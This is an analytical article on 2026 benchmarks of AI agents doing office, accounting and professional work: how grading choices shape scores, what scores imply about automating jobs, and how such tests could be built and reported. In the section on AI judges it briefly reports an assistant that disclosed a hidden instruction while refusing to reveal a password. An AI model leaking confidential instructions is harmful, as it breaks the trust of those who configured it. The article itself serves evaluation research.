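| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours | AI judge with a rubric | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professionals in 55 industries | Hours to weeks | Complete and correct product only | 26.2%, GPT-5.5 | July 2026 |
| ORGWorld | Simulated companies | 9 hours | Programs, whole day or nothing | 69.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 |
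| ShellBench | Requests to AI assistants | – | AI judge or tests, every criterion | 62.5%, GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Epoch AI's own work | – | Share of an employee rubric | 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 |

Scores depend partly on how a test is graded, so these results don't show that agents are better at running an office for a day (69.6%) than at Epoch AI's research tasks (65%), or twice as good at everyday requests as at law and banking. Suppose an agent writes a report that meets nine of ten requirements. It scores 90% if the grader counts requirements, and zero if only complete success counts. If the grader compares it with a person's report, the agent wins if the person met eight requirements and loses if the person met all ten.

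A perfect score also means different things on different tests. If two equally good professionals competed on GDPval and tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and so win or tie 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% therefore means that experts preferred its work to the professionals' more often than not, not that it failed 26% of the tasks. The RLI also compares agents with a person, so its realistic maximum may be below 100% too, because a second competent freelancer would sometimes produce work that the judges liked less than the original.

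ORGWorld, ShellBench and Agents' Last Exam all give credit only when an agent completes the whole task, but the amount of work in a task differs greatly between them. An everyday request in ShellBench typically has seven or eight criteria, while an assignment in Agents' Last Exam can represent weeks of work. An agent with the same small chance of a mistake at each step would score much lower on the longer assignments.

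The best score on the RLI rose roughly tenfold between February and November, so a February score of 30% on APEX-Agents is weak evidence of what agents can do with legal and financial files in December.

### The same agents on software and office work

To find out whether the 2025 gap persists, we need results from the same agents on both software and office work, graded to the same standard. JobBench, which Li and colleagues released in May 2026, comes closest to providing them.

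Li and colleagues based their tasks on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they would like AI to take over. Reporters most wanted help checking facts across reference materials. One of the resulting tasks is to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, identify the communities at high risk and prepare the material for a story. The main set has 65 tasks, each with a folder of documents, some of which may conflict. An AI judge grades the results, using the same kind of rubric for every occupation. The agent earns the points for a line of reasoning only if every step is correct.

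On this test, strong agents did somewhat better at administrative work than at computing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.8% on administrative tasks, 46.1% on business and finance, and 39.2% on computer and mathematical tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 42.6%, 47.7% and 39.4% on the same three categories. Both did worst at management.

Whether an agent does better at administrative or computing tasks may depend on how strong it is. Of the 36 combinations of model and scaffold, nine of the ten with the highest overall scores did better at administrative tasks, compared with only nine of the other 26. This pattern is consistent with developers having improved coding first and other work later. The combinations are not independent, though, because Li and colleagues ran several of the models in more than one scaffold.

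JobBench doesn't settle the question. Its 65 main tasks cover ten groups of occupations, an average of six or seven per group, so one unusually hard task could change a group's score considerably. Li and colleagues also kept only tasks on which agents, over many attempts, had collectively passed more than 90% of the rubric. This removed tasks that no agent could do much of, and may have removed more of them from some occupations than from others. The computing tasks, like the rest, require agents to read and compare documents in a folder. That is quite different from fixing a bug in a large program, the kind of software work agents did well at in 2025.

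GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, also includes software engineering, finance and law among its 11 fields, and its scores are much lower. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. But the fields are not all scored by the same standard. By default, Kan and colleagues count only complete success in finance and law, though they gave partial credit in a second ranking because those fields were so difficult. Safety filters also lowered some scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment by blocking the models' attempts.

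In Epoch AI's study, the agents did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. This favours software, but the difficult tasks required judgement, such as planning research or picking up a visual style from examples, and were not chores that people consider simple. The study's 11 tasks are also too few to show whether the agents did better because the assignments were clear or because of the field.

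No test from 2026 settles whether office work is still harder for agents than software work that people find equally hard. But the evidence suggests that the large gap of 2025 has narrowed for the strongest agents, and may have closed. On JobBench, the strongest agents did at least as well at administrative work as at computing, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed most of the office days in ORGWorld. The low completion rates in Xuan and colleagues' SWE-CoWork suggest that software work can be as difficult for agents as office work when it depends on colleagues, though neither of the two leading models there was Claude Fable 5.2. There is much less reason to think that office work has stopped being a problem for the 13 models that completed less than a fifth of the days in ORGWorld.

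How hard a task seems to people still doesn't match how hard it is for agents. GPT-6 Astra can solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, which are beyond almost everyone, but it failed more than a third of its attempts at ShellBench's everyday requests. Part of the contrast comes from ShellBench's strict grading, since a busy person might also choose the right restaurant and forget to name the files. Koc and colleagues compared models only with each other, not with people.

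## What can benchmark scores say about automating jobs?

Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the simulated workdays in ORGWorld, but that doesn't mean a firm could hand over 69.6% of its office work. To draw conclusions about jobs from a score, we have to assume that the tested tasks resemble those of a real occupation, that an agent able to do the tasks could do the job, and that firms would then use it. Bookkeeping is useful for checking these assumptions because it has a reputation as routine work and researchers released two detailed tests of it in 2026.

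### What a bookkeeper does and what benchmarks test

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks set in ten invented companies at the end of a month. Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, a finance software company. Agents must reconcile records, enter transactions, explain differences from the budget, and assign costs and income to the right month. They get a short request and must find the files they need, 7.5 on average. An AI judge grades the answer against a rubric.

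In *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a model receives the text of invoices, bank statements and contracts, writes the accounting entries and compiles a balance sheet. In about a third of the 710 cases, the documents contradict each other, and the model should report the contradiction instead of producing accounts.

O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks for the occupation, which employed about 1.6 million people in the US in 2024. The table groups these tasks and gives the closest tests. The matches are approximate because they come from comparing descriptions.

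| Part of the job | Tasks listed | Closest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and coding transactions | 6 | APEX-Accounting, FinBalance |
| Checking and reconciling records | 4 | APEX-Accounting, FinBalance |
| Calculations, trial balances and reports | 5 | APEX-Accounting, FinBalance |
| Payroll, bills, payments, orders, tax forms and stock records | 6 | A few tasks in TheAgentCompany and OSWorld 2.0 |
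| Answering questions, following up on accounts, general office duties | 3 | Office simulations such as ORGWorld, in part |
| Following laws and company policies | 1 | Part of many tests |
| Handling cash, cheques and office machines | 3 | None |

The two accounting benchmarks cover at least part of 15 of the 28 tasks (54%). The list doesn't give the hours a clerk spends on each task, so we can't calculate what share of the job that is. A clerk might enter transactions all day and complete a tax form once a quarter.

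The tests also simplify the tasks they cover. A clerk who finds a payment without an invoice can call the supplier. In the O\*NET survey, 86% of bookkeeping clerks said they used the telephone daily, and 67% said they had daily face-to-face discussions. Benchek and colleagues left out every task that needed another person's help. They acknowledge that this removed a skill accountants use constantly, knowing when to ask instead of assume. They also left out tax, audits and work in several currencies.

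### Why a score can be too high or too low

Claude Fable 5 led APEX-Accounting in July, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. That score is much too high as an estimate of the share of tasks a firm could hand over, because it includes partial credit. No model completed more than 21.5% of the tasks even once in eight attempts, and none completed more than 2.6% all eight times.

A coding score would have been even more misleading. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that the same model scored 95.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which counts only complete repairs.

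On the other hand, 56.4% may be too low as a measure of ability at ordinary bookkeeping. Benchek and colleagues chose their companies partly because three earlier models had scored badly on the tasks. The result is also out of date, as Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now shows a top score of 71.5%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark has shrunk to 100 tasks, however, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. According to Mercor, the best models still complete only a small share of tasks on the first attempt.

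The top score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of banking, consulting and legal work, was 30% in February and is now 84.2%. Mercor doesn't explain on its leaderboard how it calculates the newer score. If the newer score includes partial credit and the older one did not, the real improvement is smaller than it looks.

FinBalance shows how much a score can depend on the tools a model has. DeepSeek Chat produced a correct balance sheet in 6.7% of the cases without contradictions. When Tumpati and colleagues had a program add up the model's own entries, the balance sheet was correct in 47.3% of those cases. Accounting software does this addition automatically, so 6.7% understates how useful the model would be in an office.

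The higher figure ignores whether the entries cite the right documents. In a smaller set of tests, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents. A firm that had to justify its accounts to an auditor could not rely on those entries.

Spending limits can lower a score too. With a budget of $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the APEX-Accounting criteria, and with $50 it met 55.2%. Switching to a scaffold modelled on Ramp's own system raised scores by an average of only 1.2 percentage points.

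Benchmark scores can overstate ability when a model has already seen the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public tasks of GDPval, the test of professional work, but 75.8% on Mercor's extended version, which includes newly written tasks. The model may have seen the public tasks in training, or Mercor's tasks may be harder.

These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way, so an employer can't work out from the 71.5% figure how well an agent would handle the firm's own books, or even be sure whether the figure is too high or too low.

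### From separate tasks to a whole job

In 2025, when the best agents had a time horizon of about an hour on software tasks, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take much less than an hour. It gave three reasons: time horizons differ greatly between fields, real work often needs success rates far above 50%, and tasks are hard to separate from the rest of a job.

The emails illustrate the last reason. To answer a message about a possible job, an AI system would have to know whether the recipient was interested and when they were free. To follow up on a project conversation, it would have to know what the two people had said. A language model could write either email well once it had this information, but gathering the information is much of the work.

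Some of these obstacles have become smaller. Epoch AI's example of a field where agents were weak was the short desktop tasks in OSWorld, and agents can now do most of them. Epoch AI also estimated that a one-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink about a hundredfold, to less than a minute, at 99% success. The same reduction would shorten today's longest 50% horizon from 27 hours to about 16 minutes, but this figure is very rough because METR doesn't have enough short tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

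A firm can more easily give an agent access to its calendars and old messages than to in-person conversations. Epoch AI points out that recording those conversations would create privacy and security problems.

METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of any professional's work, partly because most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

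Brand and Burnham reach a similar conclusion about GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. In each, the agent receives one set of instructions and delivers one result, without the discussions in which clients and managers usually work out what they want. They argue that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. People would delegate more of the work and spend more of their own time planning and checking it.

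Programming already looks something like this. Anthropic found that in sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

### What checking costs

The time saved by delegating a task to an agent depends heavily on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks that take a person an hour, and someone spends ten minutes checking each result and redoes the failures by hand. The average human time per task is then 10 + 0.3 × 60, or 28 minutes. The agent saves 32 minutes per task, or 53% of the time, even though its success rate is 70%.

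| Time to check each result | Human time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 23 minutes | 62% |
| 10 minutes | 28 minutes | 53% |
| 20 minutes | 38 minutes | 37% |
| 30 minutes | 48 minutes | 20% |
| 42 minutes | 60 minutes | 0% |
| 60 minutes | 78 minutes | −30% |

The time an agent saves per task is its success rate multiplied by the length of the task, minus the checking time. With a 70% success rate on one-hour tasks, the agent saves time only if checking each one takes less than 42 minutes.

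The example is pessimistic because it treats a failed result as worthless. If a person could repair each failure in half an hour, the saving would rise to 68%. But it is also optimistic, because it leaves out the time needed to write the instructions and assumes that the checker notices every failure. If the checker missed a fifth of them, 6% of the finished work would be wrong. People would also redo fewer tasks, which would raise the measured saving from 32 minutes to almost 36, so a firm that counted only hours would see careless checking as an improvement.

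Bookkeeping can be slow to check. In one APEX-Accounting example, Muse Spark 1.1 had to compare a law firm's record of costs it had advanced for clients with the firm's main accounts. The agent correctly reported that both had a balance of zero. But the firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense instead of as advances, and the agent never opened the document that would have shown this. A supervisor who only confirmed that the balances matched would also have missed the error. Finding it would have meant going back through the bills and agreements, which is much of the original task.

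The July results leave little time for such checks. No model completed more than 21.5% of the tasks even with eight attempts, so no model's success rate on a single attempt could have been higher. If a person had to redo every failure from the beginning, an agent with a 21.5% success rate would save time on a one-hour task only if checking took less than 13 minutes. A clerk could often keep the correct parts of a failed attempt, so the real limit would be higher.

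### The projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will do minimally sufficient work on most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the task's length. For work at least as good as an average worker's, the range is 85% to 96%, and for work better than that it is 78% to 91%.

The projection assumes that the log-odds of success keep rising by about 0.41 a year, as they did from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, a 57% success rate on tasks of a certain length in spring 2024 would rise to about 93% in early 2030. At half that rate, it would reach about 81%. Gains in percentage points shrink as the success rate approaches 100%, and Mertens and colleagues don't expect nearly perfect results at average quality until about 2035.

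They call the projection an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving at the recent pace, even though growth in computing power may slow. The projection could still turn out too low if progress on written work has sped up in a similar way to progress on software. In March 2025 METR put the doubling time of its software horizon at about seven months, and its latest estimate is 3.6 months.

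A larger problem with applying the study to jobs is that its assignments were self-contained. A success rate of 97% on such assignments would be weak evidence that AI could handle a bookkeeper's missing invoice. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens likewise warns that the success rates are not the share of tasks that firms can or should automate. Mertens expects people and AI to divide the work of many occupations, and few occupations to disappear entirely.

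Automating some of a job's tasks could raise or lower its pay. Mertens and colleagues cite research by Autor and Thompson showing that the effect depends on how much expertise those tasks require. A bookkeeper's remaining work might need more skill and pay better if an agent took over data entry, but need less skill and pay worse if the agent took over the difficult reconciliations.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a stronger criticism of forecasts based on METR's software tasks, arguing that they reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, those that most resembled untidy real work. The human completion times came from about three successful attempts per task, by people recruited mainly through METR employees' professional networks. Witkin thinks paying these people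 by the hour encouraged them to work slowly, although METR also offered bonuses for speed.

The 30% figure is too old to describe current agents. The complaint about human times is more relevant, but its importance depends on the kind of error. If every human time were overstated fivefold, a long-range forecast would barely change, because agents would make up the difference in a little over eight months at the current pace. Witkin's more serious argument is that the times may be more inflated for long tasks than for short ones, since specialists would save the most time on long tasks. In that case the estimated doubling time would be too short, a possibility that ErnestScribbler's reanalysis could not rule out.

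One reader replied to Witkin that METR had since found similar growth in other fields. That finding makes it less likely that the trend is only a product of the software timings, but it doesn't show how close agents are to doing any particular job.

### Where people use agents

Software is still a large part of what agents do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it made up nearly half of the 998,481 actions sampled from the company's public API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. But counting actions exaggerates software's share, because a coding agent may edit the same files dozens of times while another agent finishes its job in a few steps.

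Other counts differ. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that tasks from computing occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* covers 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with an agent intended for general office work. The largest category was business processes and operations, such as gathering scattered updates. The Decoder reports that this category and text-based work made up about half of all use, and that software was a small part because developers mostly use Claude Code.

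Office workers are therefore giving agents a lot of work, but the figures come from one company and don't measure how much of it was correct or how much time it saved. Anthropic also estimated that, in the API data, a person oversaw 73% of actions in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Benchek and colleagues cite a survey of 277 accountants by Choi and Xie (2026), which found that AI improved the quality of their work, though the accountants worried about data security and their jobs. This finding supports using AI as an assistant, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI could do the work alone.

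Whether a firm adopts an agent also depends on how much the agent costs. In the test with a $50 budget, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $32.36 per attempt and Muse Spark 1.1 cost $5.25, although their scores were within four percentage points of each other. The median bookkeeping clerk earns $24.36 an hour, so the 32 minutes saved in the checking example would be worth about $13 in wages. At that success rate, the savings would cover an attempt costing $5.25 but not one costing $32.36. Mertens and colleagues also count the cost of connecting an agent to a firm's records and procedures, which may be too high for many small firms.

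All these steps reduce how much a better score changes a job. Suppose a bookkeeper spends half of the working week on tasks an agent can attempt, the firm uses the agent for 60% of that work, and the agent saves 53% of the time, as in the checking example. The firm saves 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.53, or about 16% of the bookkeeper's hours. If the agent's success rate rose from 70% to 90%, with the same ten-minute checks, the saving would rise to 22%. If the success rate stayed at 70% but the firm used the agent for all the work it can attempt, the saving would be larger, about 27%.

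## How should tests of workplace automation be built and reported?

Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. They propose three principles for making benchmarks better reflect real jobs: cover more kinds of work, use realistic tasks, and grade intermediate steps as well as the final result. Following each principle takes time or money and leaves some problems unsolved.

### Coverage, realism and intermediate steps

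To improve coverage, Wang and colleagues advise builders either to focus on neglected fields that are largely digital, such as management and law, or to spread tasks across many fields. They also want more tasks that involve other people. But a field counts as covered if it has even one task, so the coverage principle is of little use without a minimum number of tasks per field.

Realistic test tasks take a lot of human work to write and review. Wang and colleagues found that automatically generated tasks tend to be simplified fragments of real work and to combine fewer fields and activities than tasks written by people. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that people reviewed each of its 1,320 tasks five times on average.

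Even a task written by a professional can be unrealistically tidy, because the writer usually also chooses which files the agent sees. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tests how that choice affects scores. The researchers recreated a pharmaceutical firm from a real company's donated records before anyone wrote a task. Two industry experts then agreed on eight tasks and separately chose the files for each one, as benchmark builders normally do. Comparing an agent's scores in the whole company with its scores on each expert's files shows how much the selection changes the results. The researchers want all benchmarks to report how they selected their materials. However, few companies are likely to donate their records, and eight tasks are too few to measure ability at a job.

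Builders can write checkpoints by hand to grade intermediate steps, as in TheAgentCompany, but Wang and colleagues consider this too costly on a large scale. They suggest recording people at work and having a model divide the recordings into steps that serve as checkpoints. They also propose reporting the largest number of steps at which an agent's success rate stays above a chosen threshold, such as 80%. An employer could use that figure to decide how much of a task to delegate. But the step count is only a rough measure of complexity. When a language model compared tasks at neighbouring levels, it rated the one with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of cases. An agent that writes a script may also skip steps a person would take, and so could lose credit for a correct result.

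### Sampling from a job database or from paid work

Test builders can start from a list of what jobs involve or from work that a client has already paid for. Patwardhan and colleagues started from O\*NET. They chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay within each of the largest sectors of the US economy.

A database's main advantage is that it shows what a test leaves out. GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that the paper counts, or 14%. Selecting occupations by total pay also favours large, well-paid ones. Within each occupation, GDPval leaves out work that depends on conversations, private data or a company's own software. It also gives agents the full context, and GPT-5 did worse with less of it.

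Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) instead bought most of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* from freelancers on Upwork, paying an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Finished projects come with a real price and a professional's result, but they are not a random sample of freelance work. Of Upwork's 64 categories, 43 met the researchers' criteria and 23 appear in the final test. The researchers excluded teamwork, contact with clients, results that take time to judge, and programs that their viewing website couldn't display. They also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and this omission makes agents look weaker than they would across the whole marketplace.

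*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used Upwork but chose 322 simple jobs with a fixed price and a single stage. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of these jobs, compared with 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19.9% and 0.8%, respectively. The higher UpBench scores must come mainly from the choice of jobs and the grading, not from better tools, because the UpBench agents had no web access and only a minimal scaffold. UpBench's graders checked a list of requirements, while graders for the Remote Labor Index compared each result with the freelancer's.

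### Four ways to grade open-ended work

| Method | Agreement between graders | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Same result each time | Writing the tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Model with a rubric | 79% to 95% with people, per criterion | Writing the criteria | Poor work that meets every criterion |
| Blind comparison by experts | 71% between experts | Over an hour per comparison | Small differences between agents |
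| Final state of a simulated company | Same result each time | Building the company and its rules | Quality that no rule describes |

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether agents' work met 2,458 criteria, then gave the same decisions to 18 models. Each judge's score averages its accuracy on criteria the work met and on criteria it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on records of coding work, at 89.4%. The people scored 94.5% and 90.5% respectively against the final agreed labels, so the best models were about as reliable as trained people. In one error, a judge noted that an assistant had correctly refused to reveal a password and passed its response, even though the assistant had disclosed a hidden instruction while explaining the refusal.

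Judges would probably do worse on unedited rubrics, because Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify before testing the judges. Small error rates also add up when an agent must meet every criterion. If a judge recognises 94.7% of the criteria that a piece of work meets, and its errors are independent, work that meets all eight criteria on a list would pass only 65% of the time.

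Agreement also varies with the field and the judge. In *LexRubric* (2026), a smaller model agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of criteria. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge given notes on the correct result, though the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

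Li and colleagues checked JobBench's judge against a stronger model, not against people. The two models' scores differed by at most 0.7 points, and the cheaper one cost about $2 per run instead of about $40. But two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that a professional would accept the work.

Experts can judge qualities that are hard to put in a rubric. Mazeika and colleagues chose to have people compare the work because, in early trials, some of it met a project's criteria but fell below professional standards, especially in design. Expert grading takes a lot of time, however. For GDPval, experts made 1,980 comparisons per model, nine for each task. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took the equivalent of about a year of full-time work. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts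 agreed with each other, but it agreed less often when grading OpenAI's own stronger models. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), another model agreed with experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons, a sample so small that the underlying rate could be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

A high agreement rate between graders can also be misleading. On the Remote Labor Index, graders agreed 94.4% of the time about whether an agent's work was acceptable. But no agent then passed more than 2.5% of projects, and two graders who each passed 3% at random would agree about 94% of the time. Two of the researchers also rechecked 50 random projects and found no good work that graders had rejected, which is better evidence of accuracy. When graders had to choose which of two agents did better or call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

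In a simulated company, tests can avoid disagreement between graders by checking what the agent changed. *AutoBuddy* computes the facts an agent must report, who should receive them and, for business tasks, the correct final state of each named record. An agent can use any method that produces the right result. Checking only the named records could miss damage elsewhere, so builders should also test whether the agent left other records unchanged.

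A benchmark can combine these methods. Programs could check figures and records. Experts could then compare a random sample of the results that passed, to estimate how many a client would reject.

### Tests that AI writes and grades

del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, tried to avoid most of this human labour. They began with 2,058 core O\*NET tasks in business and finance, management, and computing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the tools and materials that an exam on each task would need. The researchers kept the 149 tasks (7.2%) that needed only text and data, and that Claude judged suitable for a remote practical exam.

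A model then wrote each exam in six steps: an overview, instructions, invented materials, an answer format, an answer key and a scoring program. The same model checked whether the exam made sense, and the scoring program had to give the answer key at least 99%. Claude produced valid exams for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and o3 for 16%. One rejected exam from o3 was supposed to test whether a programmer could correct errors, but it relied on candidates' own reports of whether they had passed.

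Thirteen models took the exams, and the best had median scores of 72% to 79%. The average was 40.5% for models released in 2024 and 66.5% for those released in 2025. Part of this rise came from more usable submissions, which have little to do with occupational skill. GPT-4o failed to submit a usable answer in 49% of cases, often because it described how to do the exam instead of doing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to do so in 43% of cases, and no 2025 model failed in more than 13%.

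Scores also depended heavily on which model wrote the exam. On the 13 tasks where all three models wrote valid exams, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 72% on Gemini's exams, 54% on its own and 26% on o3's. The results showed little sign that models generally did best on their own exams, although o3 beat the other two by a wide margin on the ones it wrote.

The method is cheap, and researchers can produce new exams whenever old ones become too easy or leak into training data. But it favours tasks that models can already specify and check. A model that misunderstands an occupation can put the same mistake in the exam and the answer key, and the key will still earn full marks. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They did not compare the models with people, but they suggest having experts inspect a sample of the exams and having freelancers take them.

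### What a human baseline requires

Without human results, a score of 75% could mean that a model is worse than most workers or that a quarter of the test is faulty. A fair human baseline comes from people who know the job and have the same tools and information as the agent.

These conditions are hard to meet together. GDPval's professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, but they based the tasks on their own work, so they may have known things that the instructions omitted. To reduce this risk, reviewers checked that another professional could complete each task from the material provided. Freelancers on the original Remote Labor Index jobs could normally have asked the client questions, but the researchers told agents not to ask any.

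Testing more people would show how often one competent person's work matches another's, but it is expensive. GDPval's 220 public tasks take an estimated 9.5 hours each on average, worth $398 at the median wage for each occupation. Paying another professional to do each one would cost about $88,000 before grading.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, has requirements for human baselines that would also suit tests of office work. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, which resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with this standard and found that the reports included many details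 inconsistently and omitted a few altogether.

### A reporting standard

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) provides a broader checklist, which also covers whether models could have seen the test or can exploit its grading. For claims about automation, a reader can start with the six items below, applied here to UpBench.

| What to look for | What UpBench provides |
|---|---|
| Results by kind of work, with task counts and intervals | Results for eight categories, without intervals |
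| Weights behind the total | Jobs per category, from 12 in translation to 91 in engineering |
| Scaffold and date | Minimal scaffold without web access, 2025 models |
| Human results | None on the same rubrics |
| Agreement between graders | Not measured |
| Work left out | Hourly jobs, multi-stage jobs and posts with missing information |

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 68% of the software jobs and 21% of the administrative ones, a gap that its total of 39.8% doesn't show. The percentages imply 13 of 19 jobs and 7 of 33, with 95% intervals of 46–85% and 11–38%, so the gap is probably real for jobs like these.

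The scaffold may account for part of the gap, because most of the administrative jobs were data entry and transcription, and the agents' tools could read only text attachments. Scaffolds also affect newer models' scores. On JobBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9% in Claude Code and 30.6% in OpenClaw. Without human results on UpBench's rubrics, we can't tell whether people would also have found the administrative jobs harder.

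The tasks a test leaves out can matter more than anything else on the list. Suppose an agent passed 75% of the exams in a test like del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler's, which covers 7.2% of the tasks in its chosen occupations. The agent would have shown that it can do 5.4% of all the tasks in those occupations. Since the other 92.8% were not tested, the true share could be anywhere from 5.4% to 98.2%.
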